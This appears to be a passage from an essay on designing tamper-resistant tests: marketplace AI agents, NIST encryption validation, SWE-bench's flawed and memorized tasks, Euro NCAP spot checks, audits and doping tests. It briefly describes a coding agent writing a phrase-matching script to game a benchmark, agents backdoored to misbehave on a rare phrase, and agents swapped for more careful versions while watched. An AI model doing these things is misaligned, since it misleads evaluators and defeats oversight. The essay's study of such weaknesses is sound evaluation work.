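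Several developers' agents will probably share a real market, so the tester should also run them together. Six developers' agents make 15 different pairs, or 21 if each agent also meets copies of itself. Testing only in pairs can miss problems that need three or more agents, such as two sellers' agents raising their prices in response to each other while a buyer's agent waits for prices to fall. A few runs with all six agents would help find these.

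Rivals' agents are less secret than scripted ones because a developer can practice with any product already on sale. This is legitimate preparation, since its customers will meet the same products. But the tester may also have access to versions that rivals have not released. If the developer receives full transcripts of those games, it learns how a competitor's next product negotiates, so the competitor has good reason not to take part. The tester could reduce this risk by returning only scores and a description of any serious failure.

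### Why the population goes stale

A background population can become outdated even if nobody leaks anything about it. It represents how others behaved before the tested agent arrived, and they may behave differently once they have to deal with that agent.

Suppose a shopping agent accepts any price up to 10% above the market average. The sellers in the test don't know this, and the agent pays 2% above that average overall. After its release, real sellers discover the limit and all start charging 9% above the average. The agent and the hidden test are both unchanged, but customers now overpay more than four times as much as the test predicted. Sellers have much more reason to study an agent that 40% of buyers use than one that 1% use, so the test becomes unreliable fastest for the most successful products.

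The response can also help the agent. Honest sellers may make their listings easier for popular shopping agents to read, and the old test would then underestimate performance. Whether the response helps or hurts, the difference is part of the deployment gap, and testing with fresh partners from the old population won't reveal it.

A tester can partly predict how sellers will respond by reversing the exploiter method from Melting Pot. The developer hands over a frozen agent, and the tester trains sellers to make as much money from it as possible. If trained sellers quickly find the 10% limit, real ones probably will too. If they find nothing, that is weaker evidence about real sellers, because the training may have been too short or the range of tactics too narrow. The result is also closer to a worst case than to a forecast, since most real sellers won't put in that much effort.

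After release, the tester can update the population based on what happens in the real market. Leibo and colleagues expected Melting Pot to improve in a similar way, as designers built better learning agents into new background populations. In a marketplace, the updates would have to include the tested products, because the next product will meet them. A later agent's lower score could then mean it is worse or its partners have become tougher. To tell which, the tester has to keep the earlier agents and run them with the new population.

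## Testing software with hidden cases and fresh inputs

Much ordinary software is easier to test than a marketplace agent, because a written standard determines the right output for every input. The tester can use the same hidden cases on every product, or generate fresh inputs for each submission and discard them afterward. Either way, the developer doesn't see the test before the first attempt, but only fresh inputs are still unknown at the second attempt.

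Suppose a program should encrypt 128-bit blocks, and the tester has 1,000 hidden blocks with their correct encryptions. The developer's first version fails, but it records every block it receives. The developer encrypts these blocks with someone else's program and stores the answers in a lookup table. The second version passes all 1,000 cases, although it can't encrypt any other block.

If the tester generates 1,000 new random blocks for the second version, the table is useless. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible blocks, so the chance that any of the new blocks is in the table is about 3 × 10⁻³³. A table with a trillion entries would raise this only to 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

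Testing with fresh inputs works only if the range of inputs is large. A developer can store every answer for a function with 256 possible inputs, though that does no harm, since a complete and correct table is a correct program. The tester also needs a way to work out the right answers to new inputs. A trusted program can compute them for a cipher, but no such program can determine how a shopping agent should reply to an angry seller.

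### How NIST tests encryption software

NIST and the Canadian government have run a test with fresh inputs since 1995. It covers approved algorithms such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which uses a secret key to turn a 128-bit block into an unreadable one. A product needs this validation before it can get the broader one for cryptographic modules under the US standard FIPS 140. Celi (2021), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)*, describes an exchange between NIST's server and a client program on the implementer's side:

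1. The client registers what the product can do, for example which key lengths it supports.
2. The server creates a set of test vectors, which are inputs with their settings, for each algorithm on the list.
3. The client retrieves the inputs, runs them through the product and sends back the outputs.
4. The server checks the outputs and reports the result. If everything has passed, the client can apply for certification.

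According to NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, anyone may practice on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the production server, which is the only way to get a certificate. Developers can therefore know the algorithm, format and testing method in advance, but not the random values, so NIST's program comes close to the rule of publishing everything except the seeds. This rule has few drawbacks in encryption, because software that gives the right output for any random input can do what the test is meant to measure.

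In *ACVP Protocol*, Fussell (2024) specifies that a validation authority uses each vector set only once. Vendors can never use an old set to get a new certificate or update an existing one, so keeping a table of past answers is pointless.

The protection is weaker within a single session, because a developer whose product fails can correct the fault and answer the same set again until the set expires. The protocol can also show the expected answer for each failed case. If a server allowed both, a developer could copy the expected answers into the second submission without correcting anything. The tester can prevent this by issuing a new set after every failure.

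### Who runs the code

In its face recognition tests, NIST runs the companies' algorithms on its own images. In its encryption tests, NIST sends inputs to the product and never receives the code. This suits companies that want to keep their code secret, and it works for chips and other hardware that would be awkward to send. But the server has no way to check which program produced the answers. A dishonest developer could compute them with a correct, freely available encryption library and get a certificate for a product that doesn't work.

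The accredited laboratory is the main protection against such a substitution, and the test itself offers none. An earlier NIST test helps detect accidental errors but is not designed to detect deliberate misrepresentation, according to *The Random Number Generator Validation System (RNGVS)* (Bassham and Keller, 2005).

Accidental errors are common enough to make such testing worthwhile. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports a NIST survey in which about half of the cryptographic modules submitted for validation had security flaws. The figure is old and covers whole modules, not just their algorithms, but the makers knew their modules would be tested.

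A marketplace tester who sends scenarios to the developer and gets back only replies has a worse version of the same problem, because a person or a much more expensive model could have written them. The tester can rule this out by running a frozen copy of the agent or by sending someone to watch the developer run it.

### Known answers and long chains

A known-answer test uses an input whose correct output the tester has worked out beforehand. NIST's description of an early testbed for DES, the encryption standard before AES, lists 291 such cases, chosen so that together they exercise every basic element of the algorithm. Fixed cases are good for this purpose because an expert can construct inputs that reach unusual parts of the calculation, which random inputs may never reach.

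The weakness of known-answer tests is that developers can get hold of them. NIST's *CAVP Testing* offers known-answer vectors for download so that developers can check their own work, but warns that this does not replace validation. Some of the current functional tests for AES use predetermined data and others use random data, according to Celi and Hammett's *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (2026). A lookup table could pass the predetermined cases but would fail the random ones.

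NIST also uses a Monte Carlo test, which runs the product many times in a chain. In the simplest AES version, the server supplies a key and a starting block. The product encrypts the block, then encrypts the result, and so on for 1,000 encryptions. It reports the last result, uses it to change the key, and begins another round. After 100 rounds, it has performed 100,000 encryptions but reported only 100 results. A mistake anywhere in a round changes everything that follows, so the server can check all the encryptions from those results. Long chains can also expose faults that a single encryption would not, such as gradually running out of memory.

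### A fault that random inputs will not find

A test with 300 random inputs has a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of inputs, according to the detection formula for random draws. The table shows how quickly this chance falls for rarer faults and compares it with the chance for a chain of 100,000 encryptions. The comparison assumes that the blocks in the chain behave like random ones, as they should with a good cipher.

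| Inputs that trigger the fault | Found by 300 random inputs | Found by a chain of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| One 128-bit value | 9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ |

More computing power doesn't help with the last row. A tester who had tried a billion random inputs per second since the universe began would have about one chance in a trillion of having found the fault. An accidental error is unlikely to depend on a single value, but a programmer could plant one that does. For example, the program might encrypt correctly until it receives one particular block, and then output the secret key.

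To find such a trigger, someone has to examine the code. In a code review, another programmer reads the source code and would notice an unexplained comparison with a 128-bit constant, unless the author had disguised it. Structural testing records which parts of the code run during the tests. After 300 random inputs, the branch that outputs the key would be recorded as never run, and the tester could examine it or construct an input that reaches it. Structural testing can still miss a fault that has no branch of its own, such as one wrong number in a table that the program always uses. A tester who doesn't have the code can't use either method.

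Inspecting a shopping agent built on a language model is harder. A reviewer can read the software around the model, and could have found the phrase-matching script that one coding agent wrote for AgentSWE. But the model itself consists of billions of numbers, with no line of code that compares the input with a secret value. Random scenarios and code review together therefore give little protection against an agent trained to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase.

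Some requirements also lie outside the test. Many encryption methods combine the message with a starting value so that identical messages don't produce identical output. In AES-GCM, a widely used method, a product must not use the same starting value twice with one key. Celi and Hammett note that the AES tests don't check this. A product could therefore encrypt every test message correctly, no matter how many fresh inputs it was given, and still be insecure in use because it repeats its starting values.

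### Ada compilers and expiring certificates

In an earlier program, the US Defense Department tested compilers for Ada, a programming language it had commissioned. It used a fixed, public set of test programs called the Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC), which it replaced from time to time. Nyberg (1989), in *Update on validating Ada compilers*, relayed an official notice that version 1.11, public since July of that year, would become the current version on 1 December. Compiler makers therefore had more than four months to work with the exact tests before that version took effect.

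The certificates expired too. According to Ada Home's *Ada Compiler Validation Capability (ACVC)*, after a new edition of the language, Ada 95, makers could choose between versions 1.11 and 2.0 until March 1997, when version 2.1 was due to become compulsory. Certificates based on the older versions would expire a year later. The Ada Joint Program Office's *Ada Validation Certificate* (1997) records that a compiler from the Irvine Compiler Corporation passed version 2.0.1 on 30 June 1997, with a certificate valid only until 31 March 1998. The test took place three months after version 2.0 was due to be replaced, so the changeover probably ran late.

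This rotation was a weak defense against designing to the test. Version 1.11 remained in use for more than seven years, which gave makers plenty of time to learn it, and a new edition of the language was an obvious reason to replace it. Expiry did prevent a maker from passing once and advertising the result forever, because a compiler that had passed the old tests would eventually have to pass the new ones.

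None of these documents shows whether compiler makers tuned their products to the suite. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark, which Duchêne quotes in an online discussion, that all vendors follow the successor suite even without formal testing. This suggests that they used the tests as a guide during development, but it is one participant's opinion and doesn't show that any vendor cheated.

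Using the suite as a guide may even have been desirable, because each test checks whether the compiler follows the language standard. A maker who fixes a fault found by a test will usually improve other programs that use the same feature. Intel had a different incentive with the compiler that SPEC penalized, because SPEC's benchmarks measure speed and a shortcut for one program could raise the score. An Ada compiler could in theory also have recognized the test programs. The successor program asks vendors to declare that their compiler contains no deliberate deviation from the standard. The declaration doesn't prove that this is true, but it makes it easier to penalize a vendor who is caught cheating.

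A public suite also lets vendors find mistakes in it. The *Validation Summary Report* for a Loral/Rolm Mil-Spec Computers compiler has an appendix of tests withdrawn from the suite, so a compiler's result did not depend on them.

The Defense Department's requirement ended on 29 April 1997, according to an official statement that Duchêne quotes in another post, and the suite remained freely available.

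### Hidden tests for programs that models write

In tests of code-writing models, the model writes a program from a task description, and the tester runs that program on inputs the model hasn't seen. The early benchmark HumanEval had only a few such inputs for each task, so faulty programs could pass. In 2023, the EvalPlus project automatically generated about 80 times as many inputs, and some programs that had passed HumanEval then failed.

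Additional inputs can expose a program that is wrong or that only looks up stored answers, but they can't show that a model memorized a correct program. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had memorized nearly all of HumanEval, so it could pass any number of additional tests by reproducing correct programs. To prevent this, the tester has to change the task as well as the inputs.

LiveCodeBench (2024) does this by collecting programming contest problems with their publication dates. Testers can then restrict a model's score to problems published after its training data ended. As with LiveBench, the protection fades for models trained later. Testers also need to know when the training data ended, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for that date.

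Both projects used short, self-contained problems, and developers have since moved on to larger tasks. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write the repair. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Many of these tests come from the programmers who made the original repair.

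### Tests that demand more than the task

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that even this set has serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

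In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task was to add a new feature to the diagrams made by pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail.

Another 18.8% tested for features that the description didn't mention. In one task for the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests covered all three, but the description included only one, so models that fixed just the described bug often failed. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

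OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, would be flawed. If no correct repair could pass those 82, a model that did everything right would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the test would account for most of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

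A model that has memorized the original repair can pass tests with unstated requirements, because it can reproduce the names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the setting had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from the published release notes. An unstated requirement therefore lowers everyone's score and also gives an advantage to models that have seen the answer, even though hidden tests are meant to prevent that advantage.

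OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected each one, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. The audit found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Five software engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task, and based on their judgments, 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the total. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

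The two counts are not fully independent, because both started from the same 286 tasks and would miss any broken task that the filter had passed. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, since it can blame its models' failures on faulty tests. But outside evidence supports the general finding. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports checking the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. That range can be lower than OpenAI's estimate without contradicting it, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

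These easy tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Such tasks raise scores, and overly strict ones lower them, so the average alone doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than its score.

If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 75 of its passes must come from the 219 broken ones. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and others to memory or lucky guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking organization Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

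### Hiding the test but not the requirement

NIST can fairly hide its inputs because the AES standard is public and allows only one correct output for each. SWE-bench's tests weren't based on such a standard. Programmers wrote them to check one particular repair they could already see, and the benchmark's makers then used them to judge every other repair. A developer who can't see the tests can't find out that they require something nobody specified.

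The same thing can easily happen in the marketplace. Suppose the instructions tell a shopping agent to get the customer's money back when a delivery doesn't arrive, and the hidden grader checks for a formal complaint within 24 hours. An agent that writes to the seller first and receives a full refund on the second day has done its job but fails the scenario. The developer sees only a lower score and may spend months looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. A rival who heard about the 24-hour rule from a former tester passes easily.

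Before scoring any product, the tester can give several people the written instructions, but not the grader, and have them handle each scenario. If someone follows the instructions and the grader still fails them, either the instructions or the grader needs correcting. The tester should also check that the grader fails deliberately incomplete attempts, such as one where the agent complains on time but never collects the refund.

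## Spot-checking results that car makers supply

A tester can run an encryption product on thousands of new inputs in seconds, but each test of a car needs a separate run on a track. Testing emergency braking requires a dry surface, light wind and a dummy car or pedestrian on a moving platform, and a collision can damage the equipment. Rating bodies therefore ask the maker for results under all the test conditions and check a random few themselves, in what are called verification tests.

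Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) applies this method to 27 traffic situations, such as a car approaching a stationary vehicle or a child running out from behind parked cars. Each situation has a published grid. For the stationary vehicle, the grid combines eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, with seven points of impact, which gives 56 cells. The grids have about 900 cells in total. If each run took half an hour, testing one car model once in every cell would take about 56 eight-hour days.

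### From predicted colors to a score

Before testing begins, the maker predicts a color for every cell. In the 60 km/h approach to a stationary car, green means the car avoids the collision. Yellow means it hits at up to 10 km/h, orange at up to 20, brown at up to 30, and red at more than 30. In the main part of the grid, the standard range, a green cell earns 1 point, yellow 0.75, orange 0.5, brown 0.25 and red nothing. The score for the situation is the average over its cells. Some situations, such as turning across another car's path, have only green and red.

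The maker can base its predictions on simulations, which Euro NCAP calls virtual testing, or state them without evidence, which it calls self-claim. Euro NCAP then draws cells at random from those the maker did not predict to be red. In each situation, it draws three to five cells from the standard range and two from the extended range, which adds less common speeds and impact points. In total, it makes up to 141 checks per model, covering about 15% of the cells.

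The laboratory also makes the standard-range checks a little harder than they appear in the grid. For each situation, Euro NCAP randomly picks one "robustness layer" from those the maker says its car can handle. For example, the other vehicle might stand at an angle, or a human driver might take over the steering from a robot shortly before the collision point. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the layer, and the maker loses credit for that layer in that situation. A layer that fails in two situations with the same type of road user, such as cyclists, counts as failed in all situations with that type.

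Two rules protect makers from bad luck. Because results vary between laboratories, a result counts as correct if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of the predicted color's range. If a car misses its prediction in a test without a robustness layer, two more runs are possible at the maker's expense, and the car has to pass both. For a car that meets its prediction in 90% of runs, the extra runs cut the chance of failing the check from 10% to 1.9%. For a car that meets its prediction in just 30% of runs, they cut it only from 70% to 64%.

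Some cells are too dangerous for routine track tests or too fast for the moving platforms. These "corner cases" include all head-on collisions and any rear-end test in which the car ahead is traveling at more than 100 km/h. Euro NCAP randomly selects some of the corner cases in which the maker claims some performance and requires the maker to supply a simulation or data from its own track tests for each. The random selection stops the maker from offering evidence only where its car does well. The maker still produces the evidence, so the main protection against invented data is that Euro NCAP can run any corner case itself.

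### Does overclaiming pay?

The protocol's scoring table can be used to work out whether a maker gains by exaggerating. With three standard-range checks, if the maker used virtual testing, its claimed score is multiplied by the share of checks the car passes, so two passes leave 67% of the score and one leaves 33%. Under self-claim, two passes also leave 67%, but one pass reduces the score to zero.

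Suppose a maker claims green for every cell, although a share q of the cells are really red and the rest are green. An honest maker would score 1 − q. The dishonest one claims a score of 1 and passes each check with probability 1 − q, so under virtual testing its expected score is also 1 − q. Under self-claim, it keeps the full score if all three checks pass and two-thirds if exactly two pass. The expected score is

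(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)² × 2/3 = (1 − q)(1 − q²).

If q is 20%, this is 76.8%, compared with 80% for an honest maker. Lying lowers the score by a fraction q² of the honest score, so the penalty is mild for a few wrong cells and severe for many. That is reasonable, because honest makers also get a few cells wrong.

Exaggerating by one color is worse for the maker than calling red cells green. If a share q of the cells are yellow and the rest green, an honest claim scores 1 − q/4. Calling the yellow cells green adds only a quarter of a point per cell, but a failed check lowers the score as much as if the cell had been red.

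| Share of cells falsely called green | Honest score if they are red | Honest score if they are yellow | Expected score of the false claim, virtual testing | Expected score of the false claim, self-claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97.5% | 90% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% | 80% | 76.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

These figures assume that the maker knows the true color of every cell, that the draws are independent, that a car never passes a check by luck, and that the only penalty for a failed check is the one in the scoring table. The most important assumption is that the remaining cells are green. Suppose a weaker car has 80% orange cells and 20% red ones. Its honest score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If the maker calls the red cells green, the claimed score rises to 60%, and the car still passes 80% of its checks on average. Lying then raises the expected score to 48% under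 virtual testing and 46% under self-claim, because each false green adds a full point to the claim, while a failed check takes away a share of a low total. The scoring table therefore deters exaggeration about good cars better than about mediocre ones.

A correction factor would close this loophole. In tests of how badly a car's front injures a pedestrian's head, the maker also has to predict a color for every location on a grid, and the laboratory tests some of them, according to Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact*. Euro NCAP's *OEM Pre-test Data* (2026) lets the maker pay for up to ten of these tests. In one version of the method, the tester divides the points the car earned at the tested locations by the points the maker predicted there, then multiplies the maker's whole claimed score by the result. For the weaker car, the factor would average about 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds,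 which brings the claimed 60% back to 40%. Because lying then neither raises nor lowers the score on average, the tester needs another deterrent. In that version, the tester accepts only factors between 0.85 and 1.15 and investigates the cause of larger errors.

A maker that needs to reach a threshold also cares less about its average score. In the example with 20% red cells and the rest green, an honest maker is sure to earn 80%, while one that makes the false claim has a 51% chance of passing all three checks and earning 100%. A maker that needs 90% might take that gamble. In practice, though, it could gain little in any one situation. The standard range for a car ahead that brakes suddenly is worth 1.6 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, so a false claim of this size could gain only 0.32 points. To gain several points, the maker would have to lie in many situations, and its total score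 would then tend toward the average.

The 2 km/h tolerance lets car makers exaggerate more safely. In the 60 km/h test, an impact at 11 km/h is rated orange, but a prediction of yellow counts as correct up to 12 km/h. If impact speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 20 km/h, a maker could call a fifth of its orange cells yellow at little risk, raising their average value from 0.5 to 0.55. Narrowing the tolerance would reduce this gain, but more makers who predict honestly would fail because of differences between laboratories.

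### Other penalties

Other rules in the frontal-collision protocol make false claims somewhat riskier. A car needs at least half of the standard-range points in a situation to earn any robustness points there, so a maker that fails several checks may lose the robustness points too. Under virtual testing, the simulations must also match the track tests well enough. If they don't, Euro NCAP scores the whole group of related situations as self-claims, so a maker that faked its simulations would probably face the stricter rule.

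The protocol contains no separate penalty for a false claim. A maker that exaggerated 20% of the cells in every situation would almost certainly fail some of the 87 standard-range checks, but it would lose only points. Euro NCAP therefore doesn't have to prove that a wrong prediction was deliberate, but a maker risks little by exaggerating, apart from damage to its reputation if the failures become known.

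Euro NCAP is stricter about the car itself, because checks are worthless if the test car differs from the cars on sale. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires test cars to come from normal production and be selected at random. If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense. For the maker's next two models, it also stops using one of its usual selection methods and instead takes cars, for example, from dealers' stock at least a month after the first customers receive theirs. If the maker refuses to pay, Euro NCAP may fund the new test itself and publish that the car contained prototype parts.

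A maker can't avoid scrutiny by withholding its data either. If the maker pays for the rating, Euro NCAP won't start testing or publish a rating until the data arrive. If a Euro NCAP member pays, the car gets no score for the part of the assessment that lacks data.

### From test points to a published range

The grids are part of a broader attempt to make it harder to design to the test. In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy reports that Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, said the organization had mostly tested single points for 30 years, such as one speed and one overlap between the car and the barrier. Makers who wanted five stars optimized for those points, which he called "the downside of Euro NCAP". The organization is now moving to a "domain", a published range of speeds and configurations within which it can run any test.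 It has begun with crash avoidance in 2026 and intends to do the same for crash protection.

A car that brakes properly in every cell of the grid would probably brake properly in between, so preparing for all of it should improve the car. Preparing for only some of the conditions is risky. For example, in tests at crossings, Euro NCAP has the laboratory choose at random whether the other vehicle comes from the left or the right, so a maker that prepared for only one side, as some did for IIHS's small overlap test, would have an even chance of failing.

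The range also includes objects that might confuse the sensors. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists objects such as a trash bin, parked bicycles, bollards and a traffic light pole near the path of a crossing pedestrian, and gives their exact distances. But the maker normally supports its claims about these cases with data from real driving, and a laboratory adds a random case from the list only if Euro NCAP asks for one. A maker could therefore exaggerate these claims with less risk than in the ordinary cells.

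No grid can include everything a car will meet on the road. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that it would check the accuracy of speed-limit information during on-road drives from 2026 and update its protocols every three years. According to Smy, the on-road tests will expand to other driver assistance systems in 2029, with test drivers covering long distances in varied conditions.

Driving on real roads can reveal part of the deployment gap, because the conditions don't come from a list that the tester wrote. It works best for common events. A car passes many speed signs in a day, so a few days' driving gives a fairly stable error rate for reading them. Emergencies are too rare for this, so laboratories still have to test emergency braking on a track. Comparisons between cars are also less exact, because even on the same route they meet different traffic and weather.

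### Checking a crash simulation against a sled

Makers also supply simulated crashes, which Euro NCAP uses to rate protection in conditions that it doesn't test physically. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) requires the maker to submit its results before anyone knows how the physical comparison will turn out. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The maker shows that its computer model of the crash-test dummy behaves like the physical dummy.
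2. It simulates a set of crashes and submits the results at least two weeks before the physical tests.
3. Two of those crashes are repeated on a sled, which carries the car's seats, belts and airbags and reproduces the deceleration of a crash.
4. Euro NCAP compares the two sets of measurements. If they agree well enough, it uses the other simulated crashes in the rating.

The maker has to use the same vehicle model throughout. If the comparison fails, Euro NCAP may let the maker rerun the two simulations, but only to correct for sled test conditions, such as the dummy's starting position or the exact deceleration. The maker can't change the airbag model to fit the result.

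The comparison uses two criteria. For certain sensors, a standard measure of how closely two curves match must exceed 0.5. The simulation must also predict the injury measurements that determine the rating. Whenever the physical value is at least half the permitted limit, the simulated value must differ from it by less than 30% of that limit. If the limit for chest compression is 50 mm and the dummy's chest compresses by 40 mm on the sled, the simulation passes with any value between 25 and 55 mm, so it can make the car look considerably safer than it is.

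A more serious weakness is that the maker knows in advance which two crashes will be repeated. It could adjust its model to match its own sled tests of those two crashes, while the model remained inaccurate for the rest. Agreement on the two known crashes would then be little evidence that the simulations that count toward the rating are accurate. Submitting results early prevents the maker from changing them after the official test, but it can still tune the model to those two crashes beforehand.

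In its crash avoidance tests, Euro NCAP prevents this by choosing the comparison cases at random. Under its *Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*, the maker first compares its simulations with its own track tests and predicts colors for the grid. Euro NCAP then picks random cells, the maker supplies the simulated data for them, and a laboratory tests the same cells on a track. Doing the same with sled tests would cost more, but even choosing two crashes at random from a longer list would force the maker to simulate every crash on the list accurately.

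### Audits in the United States

American rating bodies also rely partly on makers' results. IIHS has accepted makers' data and video for some crash ratings, such as those from its older frontal test with a wider overlap, and has audited those results with its own tests. In the US government's New Car Assessment Program, the road safety agency pays for the crash tests behind the star ratings, but for some driver assistance features it has let makers report that a model meets its criteria and has tested a selection of models. The agency's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) on pedestrian protection also provides for self-reporting and verification tests. It lists self-reporting among the differences from Euro NCAP's procedure.

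Auditing a selection of models requires larger penalties than checking every model. Suppose a false claim is worth G to a maker, and the tester audits a share a of models. If an audit exposes the claim, the maker loses G and pays a further penalty K. Lying pays on average whenever

(1 − a)G > aK.

If auditors check one model in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain from a false claim to deter a maker that cares only about its average payoff. Correcting the rating would not be enough, because nine false claims in ten would go unnoticed. Euro NCAP can use milder penalties because it checks every rated model in every situation.

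A marketplace tester could use either approach. The developer would report a pass rate for each of the 100 kinds of disturbance, and the tester would check some at random. A single failed run would be weak evidence against a claim, because an agent with a true pass rate of 95% fails one run in 20. Suppose the developer claims 95% for one kind, and the tester runs 20 fresh scenarios of that kind and accepts the claim if the agent passes at least 17. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% would fail this check 1.6% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 60% would pass it 1.6% of the time. Checking five kinds this way would take 100 runs.

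### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such checks change behavior comes from a field experiment outside the car industry, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to have an auditor measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing a customer.

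The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. Under this system, auditors were allocated to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked the auditors' work by repeating some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

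Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

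The experiment can't show how much of this effect came from random back-checking, because the treated factories got random assignment, central pay and back-checks together. Random assignment and central pay removed the auditor's reason to please the factory, which may have been enough to make some auditors honest. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but a comparison between the two years would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. The bonus did depend on back-checks, since the regulator would otherwise have had nothing to compare the reports with.

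A related experiment in Gujarat by an overlapping group of researchers suggests that checking alone may do little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues had the regulator inspect a random set of factories more often. These factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution limits, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. The extra inspections found no more of the extreme polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties. The comparison is indirect, because these were inspections of factories rather than checks on auditors' reports, but the result fits the calculation for car makers, in which deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of being caught.

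Car ratings have a milder version of the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits. Whoever pays for a Euro NCAP rating, often the maker, normally chooses the laboratory. Euro NCAP has the final say and doesn't allow a brand to use the same laboratory more than three times in a row. This limits how dependent a laboratory can become on one customer, but a laboratory can still hope to win later work by pleasing a maker. Following Gujarat's example, Euro NCAP could assign laboratories at random, pay them from a common fund and have another laboratory repeat a few of the tests.

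## Testing without notice and retesting stored samples

In a no-notice test, the tested party doesn't know the test date in advance. This matters when people or companies can quickly change their behavior for a test. An athlete can stop taking a drug beforehand, a factory can cut its emissions for a day, and a company that runs a shopping agent on its own servers can switch to a more careful version while a tester is watching. A crash laboratory doesn't need to hide its test date, because a car can't be strong only during the week of the test.

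The content of an unannounced test can be public. Athletes know which substances are prohibited and that laboratories will look for them in urine and blood. If they don't know the day, the only sure way to pass is to stay clean all the time, which is what the tester wants. The tester randomizes the day of the test instead of the scenario. Because the test falls on an ordinary training day, the result is also better evidence of actual use than the result of an announced test would be.

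### The odds of catching one course

Anabolic steroids help athletes build muscle over weeks of training, and much of the benefit remains after the drug becomes undetectable. An athlete can therefore stop taking them early enough to test clean at a competition and still have the extra strength.

Suppose one course of a drug is detectable for ten days, and an agency tests the athlete on six random days a year. Each test has a 10/365 chance of falling within those ten days, so the probability of catching the athlete is

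1 − (1 − 10/365)⁶ ≈ 15%.

An athlete who takes six separate courses is detectable on 60 days of the year, which raises the probability of detection to 1 − (1 − 60/365)⁶, or about 66%. If the athlete knows the six test dates, both figures fall to nearly zero, because the athlete can easily schedule the courses between them.

| Random tests per year | Detectable on 2 days | Detectable on 10 days | Detectable on 60 days |
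|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 42% |
| 6 | 3% | 15% | 66% |
| 12 | 6% | 28% | 88% |

The last column also applies to a single course that a better laboratory method can detect for 60 days. To reach 66% with the ten-day method, the agency would need 39 tests a year instead of six. All these figures assume that the laboratory never misses the drug while it is detectable and that the athlete always gives a sample.

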